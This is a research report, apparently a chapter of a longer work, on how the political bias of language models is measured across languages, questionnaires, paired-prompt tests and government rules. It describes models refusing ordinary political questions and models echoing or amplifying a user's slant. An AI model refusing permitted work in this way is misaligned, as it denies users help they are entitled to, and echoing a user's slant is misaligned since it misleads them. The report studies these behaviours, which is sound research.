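- Scalar invariance means that the starting levels are equal too. Only then can researchers compare average scores between groups.

Suppose a French translation makes a statement sound harsher, so everybody's agreement falls by one point on a ten-point scale. Researchers can still compare French respondents with each other. But if they compare French answers with English ones, they will mistake the one-point effect of the translation for a political difference.

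Using the French version for both the model and the French public would remove the error caused by its harsher wording from the measured lean, just as a shift shared by the experts cancels when researchers compare a model with parties that the same experts rated. This works only if the harsher wording affects the model as much as it affects people. That isn't guaranteed, because a model may associate a phrase with particular websites or parties in its training text.

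### The Political Compass in English, Spanish and French

*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, October 2026) tested five models on the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. The researchers submitted each of the 62 propositions separately, so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and ran the questionnaire four times in each language. These are the economic scores, where −10 is furthest left.

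| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

Every model scored left of zero in all three languages, but the order of the five models changed. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals involve Mistral Large, which was furthest right in English and furthest left in Spanish. Some of the other reversals mean little because the models were almost level. For example, GPT-4o and Mistral Large were only 0.06 points apart on the social axis in English.

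The official translations are not the main cause of the shifts between languages, since 12 of the 13 most robust shifts survived when the Spanish and French versions were redone with the translation program DeepL. Rewording had a larger effect. When each version was paraphrased by translating it into German and back, GPT-3.5's rightward economic shift in Spanish disappeared, and four of the five models now scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English. Rewording the English version alone moved four models' economic scores to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Nine of the ten economic shifts between English and another language were smaller than that 2.5-point shift.

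A researcher who uses only one wording in each language can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the wording. A different questionnaire, from the website IDRlabs, also produced differences between languages, but often for other models or in other directions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues conclude that a score describes a particular combination of model, language and questionnaire version. This conclusion fits their evidence better than the claim that a model has one ideology in French and another in English.

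### A study that found few differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Of 15 models, they kept the six that passed at least half of the tests for giving consistent answers under rewording. Overall, these models' answers did not differ significantly between English and any of the other languages. They did differ on some single issues. For example, the models favoured environmental protection more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

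They then trained two of the models further on statements from English-language party manifestos, rewarding left-wing answers in one version and right-wing answers in another. The models' answers moved in the trained direction by nearly the same amount in all five languages. This is good evidence that a political change made in English spreads to related languages. It doesn't rule out differences between languages that existed before the training. For example, French and English answers that start two points apart will still be two points apart if both move three points left.

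Both studies tested a version of GPT-3.5. It passed Weeber and colleagues' consistency tests and gave similar answers across languages on at least six of their eight issues, but its economic score on the Political Compass moved almost five points between English and French. Leaving out unstable models therefore can't explain the whole disagreement between the studies.

The questionnaires and the scoring probably matter more. Voting advice statements are mostly about specific policies, while many Political Compass propositions are slogans. Weeber and colleagues reduced every answer to agree or disagree, so a change from "agree" to "strongly agree" didn't affect their results, although it changes a Political Compass score. They also averaged over many prompt wordings, which would remove some of the instability that Levy Yeyati and colleagues found when they reworded the questionnaire.

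Averaging across models can also hide differences. On the Political Compass, the five models' economic scores shifted by an average of only 0.05 points in Spanish, because GPT-3.5 moved right and Mistral Large moved left. But Weeber and colleagues also found few significant differences within individual models.

The choice of languages may be another reason their results differ from those of broader studies. All five of their languages are western European and have plenty of training text. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the Political Compass in 14 languages and found significant variation despite using 11 paraphrases. According to Levy Yeyati and colleagues, those paraphrases changed only the text around each proposition, so they could not remove the effect of the proposition's own wording.

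### A neutral point made from the model's own arguments

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, November 2026) tested 11 models from five countries using writing tasks instead of a fixed questionnaire. The experiment covered 16 languages and 14 topics, including immigration, democracy and public transport. For each of the 2,464 combinations of model, language and topic ("cells"), the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request.

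The researchers turned each passage into a list of numbers with an embedding model, a program that gives similar texts similar numbers. For each cell, they trained a logistic equation to tell the passages for the position from those against it, and then applied it to the neutral passages. If the equation gives a passage the probability p of arguing for the position, then

score = 2p − 1

so a passage with p = 0.6 scores 0.2, slightly towards the case for. The cell's neutral point is the average for its ten neutral passages, after standardising and combining the results from three embedding models. The baseline is the midpoint between the two cases that the same model argued in the same language, so nobody has to decide which side is left-wing.

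The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in these scores is associated with the language, the topic and the model. Each share below includes interactions, such as a language that changes scores only on certain topics. The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Source of variation | Share of systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 62% | 7.4% |
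| Topic | 26% | 3.1% |
| Model | 12% | 1.4% |
| Differences within cells | | 88% |

Language therefore accounts for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But systematic variation is only 12% of the total, and the other 88% comes from differences between the ten neutral passages in each cell, which all had differently worded prompts. Setting the models to give their most predictable answers hardly changed this share, so most of it reflects the prompts rather than chance. When someone asks for a single text, the wording of the request will usually matter more than the language.

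Few languages have a general lean that researchers could subtract. Most of the language effect depends on the topic, and two languages that are far apart on one topic may be close or in the opposite order on another. The pattern was similar across models, and each model's results by language and topic correlated on average at 0.61 with the mean of the other ten models.

This agreement could come from the models or from the prompts, because all 11 models received the same translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the topic names and other short phrases once into each language. If its Swahili word for "opposing" were too weak, every model might write a milder case against the position, and all the neutral points would shift together. An automatic check flagged a possible problem of this kind in 29 of the 225 translated words that tell the model which side to take. Amayuelas and colleagues also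 compared synonyms within each language. Changing the synonym moved the neutral point by 0.16, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. This makes it less likely that translation alone explains the agreement, but only a second, independent translation could properly test that.

Some of the English phrases are ambiguous. On AI regulation, for example, models had to argue for or against "algorithmic governance", which can mean governing algorithms or governing with them. A translation may have to choose one meaning.

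A neutral point can also move when the neutral passages stay the same. Suppose we place passages in both languages on the same invented scale, with the neutral ones at 0. If the case for a position is at 4 and the case against it is at −4, the neutral passages are exactly in the middle. If the case against is milder in the other language, at −2, the midpoint rises to 1 and the same neutral passages appear to lean against the position. The experiment is good evidence that balance differs between languages, but it doesn't show that a model is further left in one of them.

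### Differences that don't follow local opinion

Most of the evidence suggests that models do not adapt to the people who speak each language. Amayuelas and colleagues found no match with cultural values beyond chance, and the small differences that Weeber and colleagues measured did not follow those in European opinion surveys. If models did adapt, the differences between their answers in different languages might be useful.

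Switzerland makes it possible to compare languages within one country, because the government publishes referendum texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, compared with 50% for Mistral Large. Mistral supported 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the time in Romansh. Llama 4 Maverick supported 65% in German and 94% in Italian.

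The differences between the models' French and German votes did not follow the differences between French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss voters. With 48 referendums, the test would have missed a modest relationship almost half the time. Even so, Mistral's jump in Romansh looks much more like poor handling of the language than knowledge of its speakers' politics.

### Does the developer's country matter?

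*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) compares models by asking them to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between models from different regions and between languages for the same model. American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models fell into an internationally focused group and a domestically focused one.

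The Swiss questionnaire results seem to contradict this, since the developer's country did not predict a model's position across 66 models from five countries. Peng and colleagues likewise found no effect of region on their American questions. But a questionnaire on domestic policy may hardly cover state authority and political freedom. A Chinese and an American developer could produce models that agree about a Swiss minimum wage but disagree on those topics, for example about a Chinese dissident.

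Even where models differ by region, the paper's title claims more than a comparison of descriptions can show. A Chinese model may reflect its developer's views, Chinese law, the available Chinese text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. Separating these influences would require training details that companies rarely publish.

### Tests for other party systems

Translating a questionnaire doesn't adapt it to the politics of the places where people speak the new language. *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) found that models' liberal lean persisted across languages, though its strength varied. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) covers more than 50 countries and 30 languages, including Amharic, Sindhi and Kurdish. Both studies used the Political Compass, so they can measure how far a model's answers in Urdu are from the test's zero, but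 not how far they are from Pakistani opinion.

*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests how models treat Indian parties and leaders. The researchers, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, showed six models pairs of sentences that were identical except for the name of a party or leader, and asked which was more logically plausible. In the American pairs, the models linked Democrats with positive statements 600 times and Republicans 48 times. They linked Democrats with negative statements 43 times and Republicans 580 times. In the Indian pairs, the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received both the most positive and the most negative associations, so a single combined score would have made the models' treatment of it look close to neutral.

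The format exaggerates differences, because a model that consistently rated one sentence slightly more plausible would produce the same counts as one with a strong preference. The BJP may also come up more often simply because it governs and appears in more news. Kumar and colleagues used only English prompts, so their results are weak evidence of what a Hindi or Tamil speaker would see.

*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) used South Korean voters as its baseline. A model played voters with characteristics drawn from the census, and 97% of the simulated moderates chose progressive candidates before the researchers corrected for bias. The paper cites a Gallup estimate that 48% of South Korean voters are moderates. At that rate, moderates alone would give progressives nearly 47% of the vote, and conservatives could hardly ever win an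 election. Conservatives do win elections there, so the simulation was clearly wrong, wherever one places the political centre. But a model that predicts voters badly could still answer them neutrally.

The main political division in Taiwan is over relations with China, so *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models in two languages on Taiwan's sovereignty rather than on taxes or welfare. The paper follows the Taiwanese foreign ministry in calling the country "Republic of China (Taiwan)". Beijing rejects that name and some supporters of independence dislike it, so even the test's wording involves a political choice.

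### One baseline for the world, or one for each country?

A global baseline would give each model a single score, which is convenient for a company that sells the same model everywhere. But someone has to decide how much weight each country gets. Weighting by population would make India and China together more than a third of the baseline, while weighting countries equally would give Iceland as much influence as India.

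Either way, the result could be far from public opinion in any given country. On a scale of sexual morality from 0 (most permissive) to 1 (most traditional), the average country in Malka and colleagues' data scored 0.75. In Norway, only 34% of people were on the traditional side of the midpoint. A model that matched the global average would seem very conservative to most Norwegians.

A separate baseline for each country describes a model's position more accurately. The same models were further left relative to Norwegian parties than to Dutch ones, and a researcher can report both results without deciding which is correct. Changing the model's answers to suit each country is a bigger step, and language is a poor guide to where a user lives, since Spanish is official in about twenty countries. Levy Yeyati and colleagues add that people who use a model in one language can't see the answers that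 others get, so they can't object to unequal treatment. The researchers have no evidence of how much effort companies put into each language, but publishing results by language would make differences visible whatever their cause.

In countries without free elections, most of the usual anchors fail. Nearly unanimous parliamentary votes don't show where members differ. Experts can rate the legal parties, but the government may have banned the main opposition. Survey respondents may hide their views because they fear punishment.

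List experiments partly solve the last problem. Researchers give half the sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, and ask people only how many they agree with. If, for example, the averages are 2.1 and 2.7, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Nobody has to reveal their answer to that statement, but this also makes it hard to tell how the answer relates to a person's other opinions, which researchers would need to know to build a left-right scale.

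Even if people answered surveys honestly, censorship could still distort the results, because it affects what people believe as well as what they dare to say. If the government has hidden a massacre, a model that describes it accurately may be far from average opinion, so treating that average as neutral would let the government influence what counts as bias. For such countries, it is safer to report how close a model is to several named positions, such as those of the government and the banned opposition, without calling any of them the centre.

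## Who decides which questions belong on the test?

The choice of questions sets part of a test's baseline. For example, a model that leans left on climate policy and right on crime looks left-wing if most of the questions are about climate. In June 2026, The Washington Post published a test that found a strong left lean in most of the models it covered. Most of the lean disappeared in a replication that changed the prompt and dropped some of the questions.

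### Thirty questions in thirty words

The Post asked six models 30 political questions and told them to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter recorded whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The figures below are from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, and the model versions are from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The last column is the difference between the first two.

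| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Left minus right, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 63 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7 |

Mediaite describes Grok and Gemini as by far the most balanced models. They have the same net lean, but Grok gave only one side of the argument in 73% of its answers, compared with 7% for Gemini.

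The questions came from the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who had used them in 2025 to study how slanted people find models' answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes them as covering "30 of the most salient issues in American politics". According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers also asked respondents what else they would ask a model and added some of the suggestions.

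In that study, 10,007 Americans judged the answers, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what a right-wing answer would be. The Post used one reporter's labels instead. The Post's method works only if each question has a right-leaning answer that people on the right give, and some don't. One question asks whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would probably say no, but a model that argued only against conquest was marked left-only. According to The Decoder, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, and this counted towards its reputation for balance.

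### The replication, step by step

The replication tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It began with the Post's instructions, then removed the word limit, then removed the rest of the instructions, and finally dropped what its author called fringe questions. Two other language models scored the answers. One of them also relabelled the Post's original answers and agreed with the reporter on 178 of 180, so the dispute is not about how to label the answers.

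| Condition | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

In the last condition, GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 81.1% of its answers and Claude did so in all of them.

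The word limit matters because 30 words leave little room for a second argument. More surprisingly, the instructions to write at ninth-grade level, to avoid the first person and not to "give the essay a title" also had an effect. Further tests suggested that the word "essay" was responsible, since it may lead a model to argue for one side as a student would, but the differences were within the margin of error.

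The published percentages are consistent with five answers to each of the 30 questions (150 in all) before the last step, a filter, and 95 answers after it, so the filter seems to have removed 11 questions. GPT-5.5 gave 51 left-only answers before the filter and 15 after it, so its answers were left-only 65% of the time on the dropped questions and 16% of the time on the rest. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to dropped questions.

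But the filter alone could not have made GPT-5.5 look balanced in the Post's test, where the model gave left-only answers to 24 of the 30 questions. Even if all 11 dropped questions had been among those 24, 13 of the remaining 19 answers (68%) would still have been left-only. So for GPT-5.5, the instructions mattered more than the choice of questions.

Each result fits a different use of the models. Röttger and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that real users rarely ask models survey questions, and few set a 30-word limit. The replication's unrestricted answers are therefore closer to ordinary use, though the Post's figures better reflect what people get from a product that gives one-sentence answers.

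### When is a question "fringe"?

The replication kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule is a sensible way to remove the question about conquest, but it also makes the test depend on a survey baseline, because the eligible questions change with public opinion.

A question about whether schools should require the measles vaccine would have failed the filter in 2019, when at most 21% of Republicans opposed the requirement, but would probably have passed by 2025. A question about sending arms to Ukraine would also have gone from failing to passing between March 2022 and late 2023. If the vaccine question were added to the 19 others and GPT-5.5 gave only the case for the requirement, its left-only share would rise from 15.8% (3 of 19) to 20% (4 of 20), even though the model had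 not changed.

The rule also favours opinions concentrated in one party. If Republicans are a third of the population, a position qualifies when 30% of them hold it, which is 10% of the country. A view that 25% of each party holds has far more supporters but doesn't qualify. And 30% is a round number, so it would help to know the results at 20% and 40%. Still, readers can check and dispute a published rule more easily than a list of questions that somebody considered salient.

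Some designers take their list of issues from outside sources instead. Lim and Röttger (2026) drew 60 issues from national American and Chinese sources and turned them into about 36,000 writing prompts in English and Chinese. This shifts much of the choice from the researchers to whoever decided what those sources would cover.

Refusals can also remove questions from the test. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test that gave seven chatbots ready-made political quizzes. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer. If a model refuses the most divisive questions, its score reflects only its answers to the milder ones.

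### Giving both sides and still choosing one

Commenters on the replication objected that a model could score as perfectly balanced on the Post's measure by mentioning arguments from both sides every time, even if it always chose the left-wing policy.

GPT-5.5 is not far from this. The replication also checked answers to the 19 remaining questions for any sign of preference, and found a leftward one in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's lean was mild, with 10.5% of its answers rated as solidly left. The wording of the questions probably contributed to some of these ratings. One of the Post's questions asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Few conservatives would say that they oppose academic freedom, so a model can be scored as left-leaning for defending something both sides claim to value.

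Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, measured this kind of imbalance on a different set of questions, drawn from 28 debate topics such as capital punishment. A professional debater had already written up to seven key points for each side of each topic. Eight models answered each question five times at each of six length settings, from a 50-word cap to no limit. A ninth model checked which of the 243 points each answer asserted, dismissed or left out. Its judgements agreed with those of two human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

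Even when allowed 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the key points on average, and shorter limits reduced the share. This helps explain the Post's results, since a model with a tight limit has to leave out most of the arguments. The models also gave more space to libertarian and left-wing points than to authoritarian and right-wing ones. On a scale where positive numbers mean a libertarian or left-wing tilt, they averaged 0.23 on social topics and 0.31 on economic ones.

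Some of that tilt comes from the list itself, which has 89 libertarian points and 83 authoritarian ones, and 41 left-wing points and 36 right-wing ones. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan calculated that a model treating every point alike would score 0.04 on the social scale and 0.06 on the economic one. They then reported how far each model was from those values. The Post's test has no such correction.

Answers on social topics also opened with a libertarian argument 62.5% of the time, and answers on economic topics opened with a left-wing one 57.3% of the time. The economic results cover only nine topics, so they are less certain. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also assumed that the two sides' points deserve similar emphasis, and they did not assess how sound the arguments were. If one side has better arguments on a topic, a good answer might give those arguments more space.

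### Questions that mix facts and values

Many political questions combine factual questions with value judgments. Whether tariffs raise prices is a factual question, but whether protecting steelworkers' jobs is worth higher prices depends on values. Questions about vaccines and climate policy divide in the same way. If a test asks only whether tariffs are good, it can score a model as left-wing for summarising what most economists think. Many Republicans would have given the same summary before Trump changed the party's position on trade.

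Combining accuracy and bias in one score makes this worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, in which four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only for bias or poor sources, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many failed for each reason. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left. In the Post's test, which used different questions and a different method, Grok gave slightly more left-only answers than right-only ones.

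In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for truthfulness can produce a political lean. They trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training, to prefer true statements to false ones. They used models of three sizes and four collections of facts on subjects such as science and everyday life, after removing the few political examples they found. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on matching topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the left-wing statements scored higher on average. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

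This doesn't show that the truth is left-wing, because the paired statements were largely opinions, which a collection of science questions can't settle. The left-wing lean was strongest on labour unions, while right-wing statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Fulay and colleagues suspected that style might explain the pattern, for example if false statements and right-wing ones both contained more negations. But a simple program using only short sequences of words clearly reproduced the pattern for just one of the four collections, and the researchers left the cause open. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have phrased one side's views more like facts. The reward models were also small by today's standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

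Lee, Yun and colleagues later used questions with known answers in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026). They collected findings from leading economics and finance journals about whether one thing raises or lowers another, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. They then selected cases where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results. The published finding matched the interventionist expectation in 507 cases and the free-market one in 371. The 20 models were right 70.3% of the time in the first group and 59.8% in the second. Seventeen models did better in the first group, while two recent Claude models did slightly better in the second. The gap was 20 points on health care but only 1 point on trade, so tariffs are a poor example of this bias.

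A model could produce much of this gap without any ideology. The interventionist expectation was right in 57.7% of the cases. Suppose a model knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist side 57.7% of the time because it has learned that such findings are more common. Then

accuracy when the interventionist side is right = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70%

accuracy when the free-market side is right = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 60%

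These are almost exactly the averages that Lee and colleagues found. But such a model would make equal numbers of mistakes in each direction, while the real models made slightly more in the interventionist direction. On average, the difference was 2.3% of all errors for commercial models and 7.3% for open ones. This is better evidence of a lean than the accuracy gap is, but the lean is small.

### Can an accurate answer be biased?

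One view is that a true answer can't be biased, whichever party it helps. Otherwise a party could make every accurate model look biased by denying a well-established fact. The Decoder objects to the Post's test on these grounds, arguing that the right-leaning position on some of its topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further, arguing that models trained to be honest and harmless will inevitably lean left. This extends the claim from facts to values, where it is much easier to dispute. Conservatives also care about preventing harm, but they often disagree with progressives about what is harmful.

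The opposing view is that a set of true answers can still be biased, because someone selected the facts. Suppose a test has 20 factual questions, and the truth is awkward for the right on 15 of them and for the left on 5. A model that answers every question correctly would get 15 left-wing points and 5 right-wing ones. If the designer had chosen more questions about the safety of nuclear power or genetically modified food, the same model could have scored as right-wing. A model can also mislead in an ordinary conversation by mentioning only the facts that suit one side.

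Accuracy is also unlikely to explain all the lean people notice. Polarization Research Lab reports that both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all of the 24 models in its study as favouring Democratic views. If Republicans were only objecting to unwelcome facts, Democrats would have less reason to agree with them.

A test can take both views into account by scoring factual questions separately and comparing a model's accuracy when the truth favours one side with its accuracy when the truth favours the other, as Lee and colleagues did. If accuracy is equal on questions of equal difficulty, there is no sign of factual bias, even if most of the true answers suit one party. This works less well where experts disagree or the evidence is changing quickly, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

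### Official definitions of neutrality

The American government has defined neutrality for the AI it buys. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to procure only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate responses "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts that DEI brings into AI, but it names no right-wing dogmas.

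The two principles can conflict. Psychologists have studied unconscious bias for decades and disagree about how well they can measure it and how much it affects behaviour. A truthful answer about it would describe that research, but an official who read the order strictly might see the topic itself as a warning sign.

The order is also less strict about political lean than its title suggests. It doesn't set a maximum score on any test. It forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. A company might therefore comply if it openly advertised a conservative model, or if its model leaned left by accident.

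The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance that December as a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, resources for users and a way to report biased answers. If an agency wants more assurance, it can ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests. The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example but doesn't list the topics, so vendors largely choose the questions. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

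Individual agencies can ask for more. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) made bias testing mandatory for purchases that mainly involve AI and called for independent tests, including prompt pairs and monitoring for drift. Vendors that don't comply can lose their contracts. But the department doesn't specify the questions or a passing score either, and it has so far exempted the contracts under which companies and universities run its national laboratories.

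China's official standard for generative AI requires developers to maintain a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and another 500 on subjects such as Chinese history and culture. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. Developers write the questions, but the standard defines the risks the questions must cover, beginning with violations of "core socialist values".

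Developers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a central European think tank that studies Asia. These lists are secret but probably include the names of top leaders and places such as Tibet and Taiwan. By November 2025, 611 AI services had completed the government registration required before a public launch. The Chinese standard openly sets a political baseline and the marks needed to pass, whereas the American rules require neutrality and let vendors choose how to test for it. A model that accurately described the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would meet the American requirement for truth-seeking but almost certainly fail the Chinese test.

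## Can bias be measured without a political baseline?

Some tests check whether a language model treats opposing requests alike, or whether it answers the same question differently for different users. These tests don't place the model on a left-right scale, so they don't require locating the political centre. The White House budget office gives paired prompts as its example of a bias test, and the companies that make Claude and ChatGPT both publish results from similar tests. But test designers still have to decide which topics have two sides, which requests match and what counts as equal treatment, and any of these decisions can introduce a political baseline.

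### Matched requests from opposing sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The tasks include writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence and telling a funny story. The two prompts in a pair make the same request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican health care policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the answers on even-handedness (whether both sides get equally good help), opposing perspectives (whether an answer acknowledges counterarguments) and refusals.

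For even-handedness, the grader has three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are similarly helpful. In Anthropic's technical report, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, a pair passes if the grader gives the third option a probability above 50%. The score is the share of pairs that pass. It doesn't show which side a model favours, so a model that gives the left better help in 10 pairs out of 100 scores 90%, and so does a model that favours the left in five pairs and the right in another five.

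| Model (2025) | Even-handedness | Ran with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time and Grok 4 almost never refused. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model. The conditions weren't quite equal, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic also trains Claude towards the ideal the test measures.

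Newer Claude models score close to the maximum for even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from requests for funny political stories and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

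In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also tested two Claude models on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge model from another company passed them on 34 to 36 of the pairs. This is only a rough check, because even a perfect score is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%.

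### What the grader counts as equal

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of the pairs that both graded for even-handedness. Human raters agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. But most pairs pass, which makes agreement easy. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 between Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The two Claude models share more of an idea of equal treatment with each other than with GPT-5.

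The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs as failures because the user hadn't received the help they asked for. Claude's reading seems closer to the stated definition, but with GPT-5 as the main grader, Llama 4 would probably have looked a good deal fairer.

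### Five kinds of fault

OpenAI varies the slant and tone of the question. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: an emotionally charged liberal one, a mild liberal one, a neutral one, a mild conservative one and a charged conservative one. On immigration, the charged liberal question complains of "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5, in its slower "thinking" mode, checks each answer for five faults:

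- User invalidation means dismissing the user's political viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes.
- User escalation means repeating and amplifying the user's slant.
- Personal political expression means presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- Asymmetric coverage means emphasising one side when the user didn't ask for only one.
- Political refusal means declining a political question without a valid reason.

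The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The highest scores among the older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Most of the bias consisted of personal opinions, one-sided coverage or escalation, mainly in response to charged questions.

OpenAI also wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity it wants, and used them to develop the grading rules and check the grader. Even these answers did not score zero, so zero is a stricter standard than the company's own examples of good behaviour. The reference answers' score would be a more realistic baseline, though it would still reflect OpenAI's idea of objectivity.

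In OpenAI's evaluation, charged liberal questions reduced the objectivity of answers more than charged conservative ones did. The models may be easier to push to the left, or the liberal questions may be more provocative. To distinguish these explanations, OpenAI could ask people from both parties to rate how provocative each question is, and then compare only questions with similar ratings.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 2% of responses were political (an invented figure), it could be as high as 0.5%.

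### Training a model to treat counterparts alike

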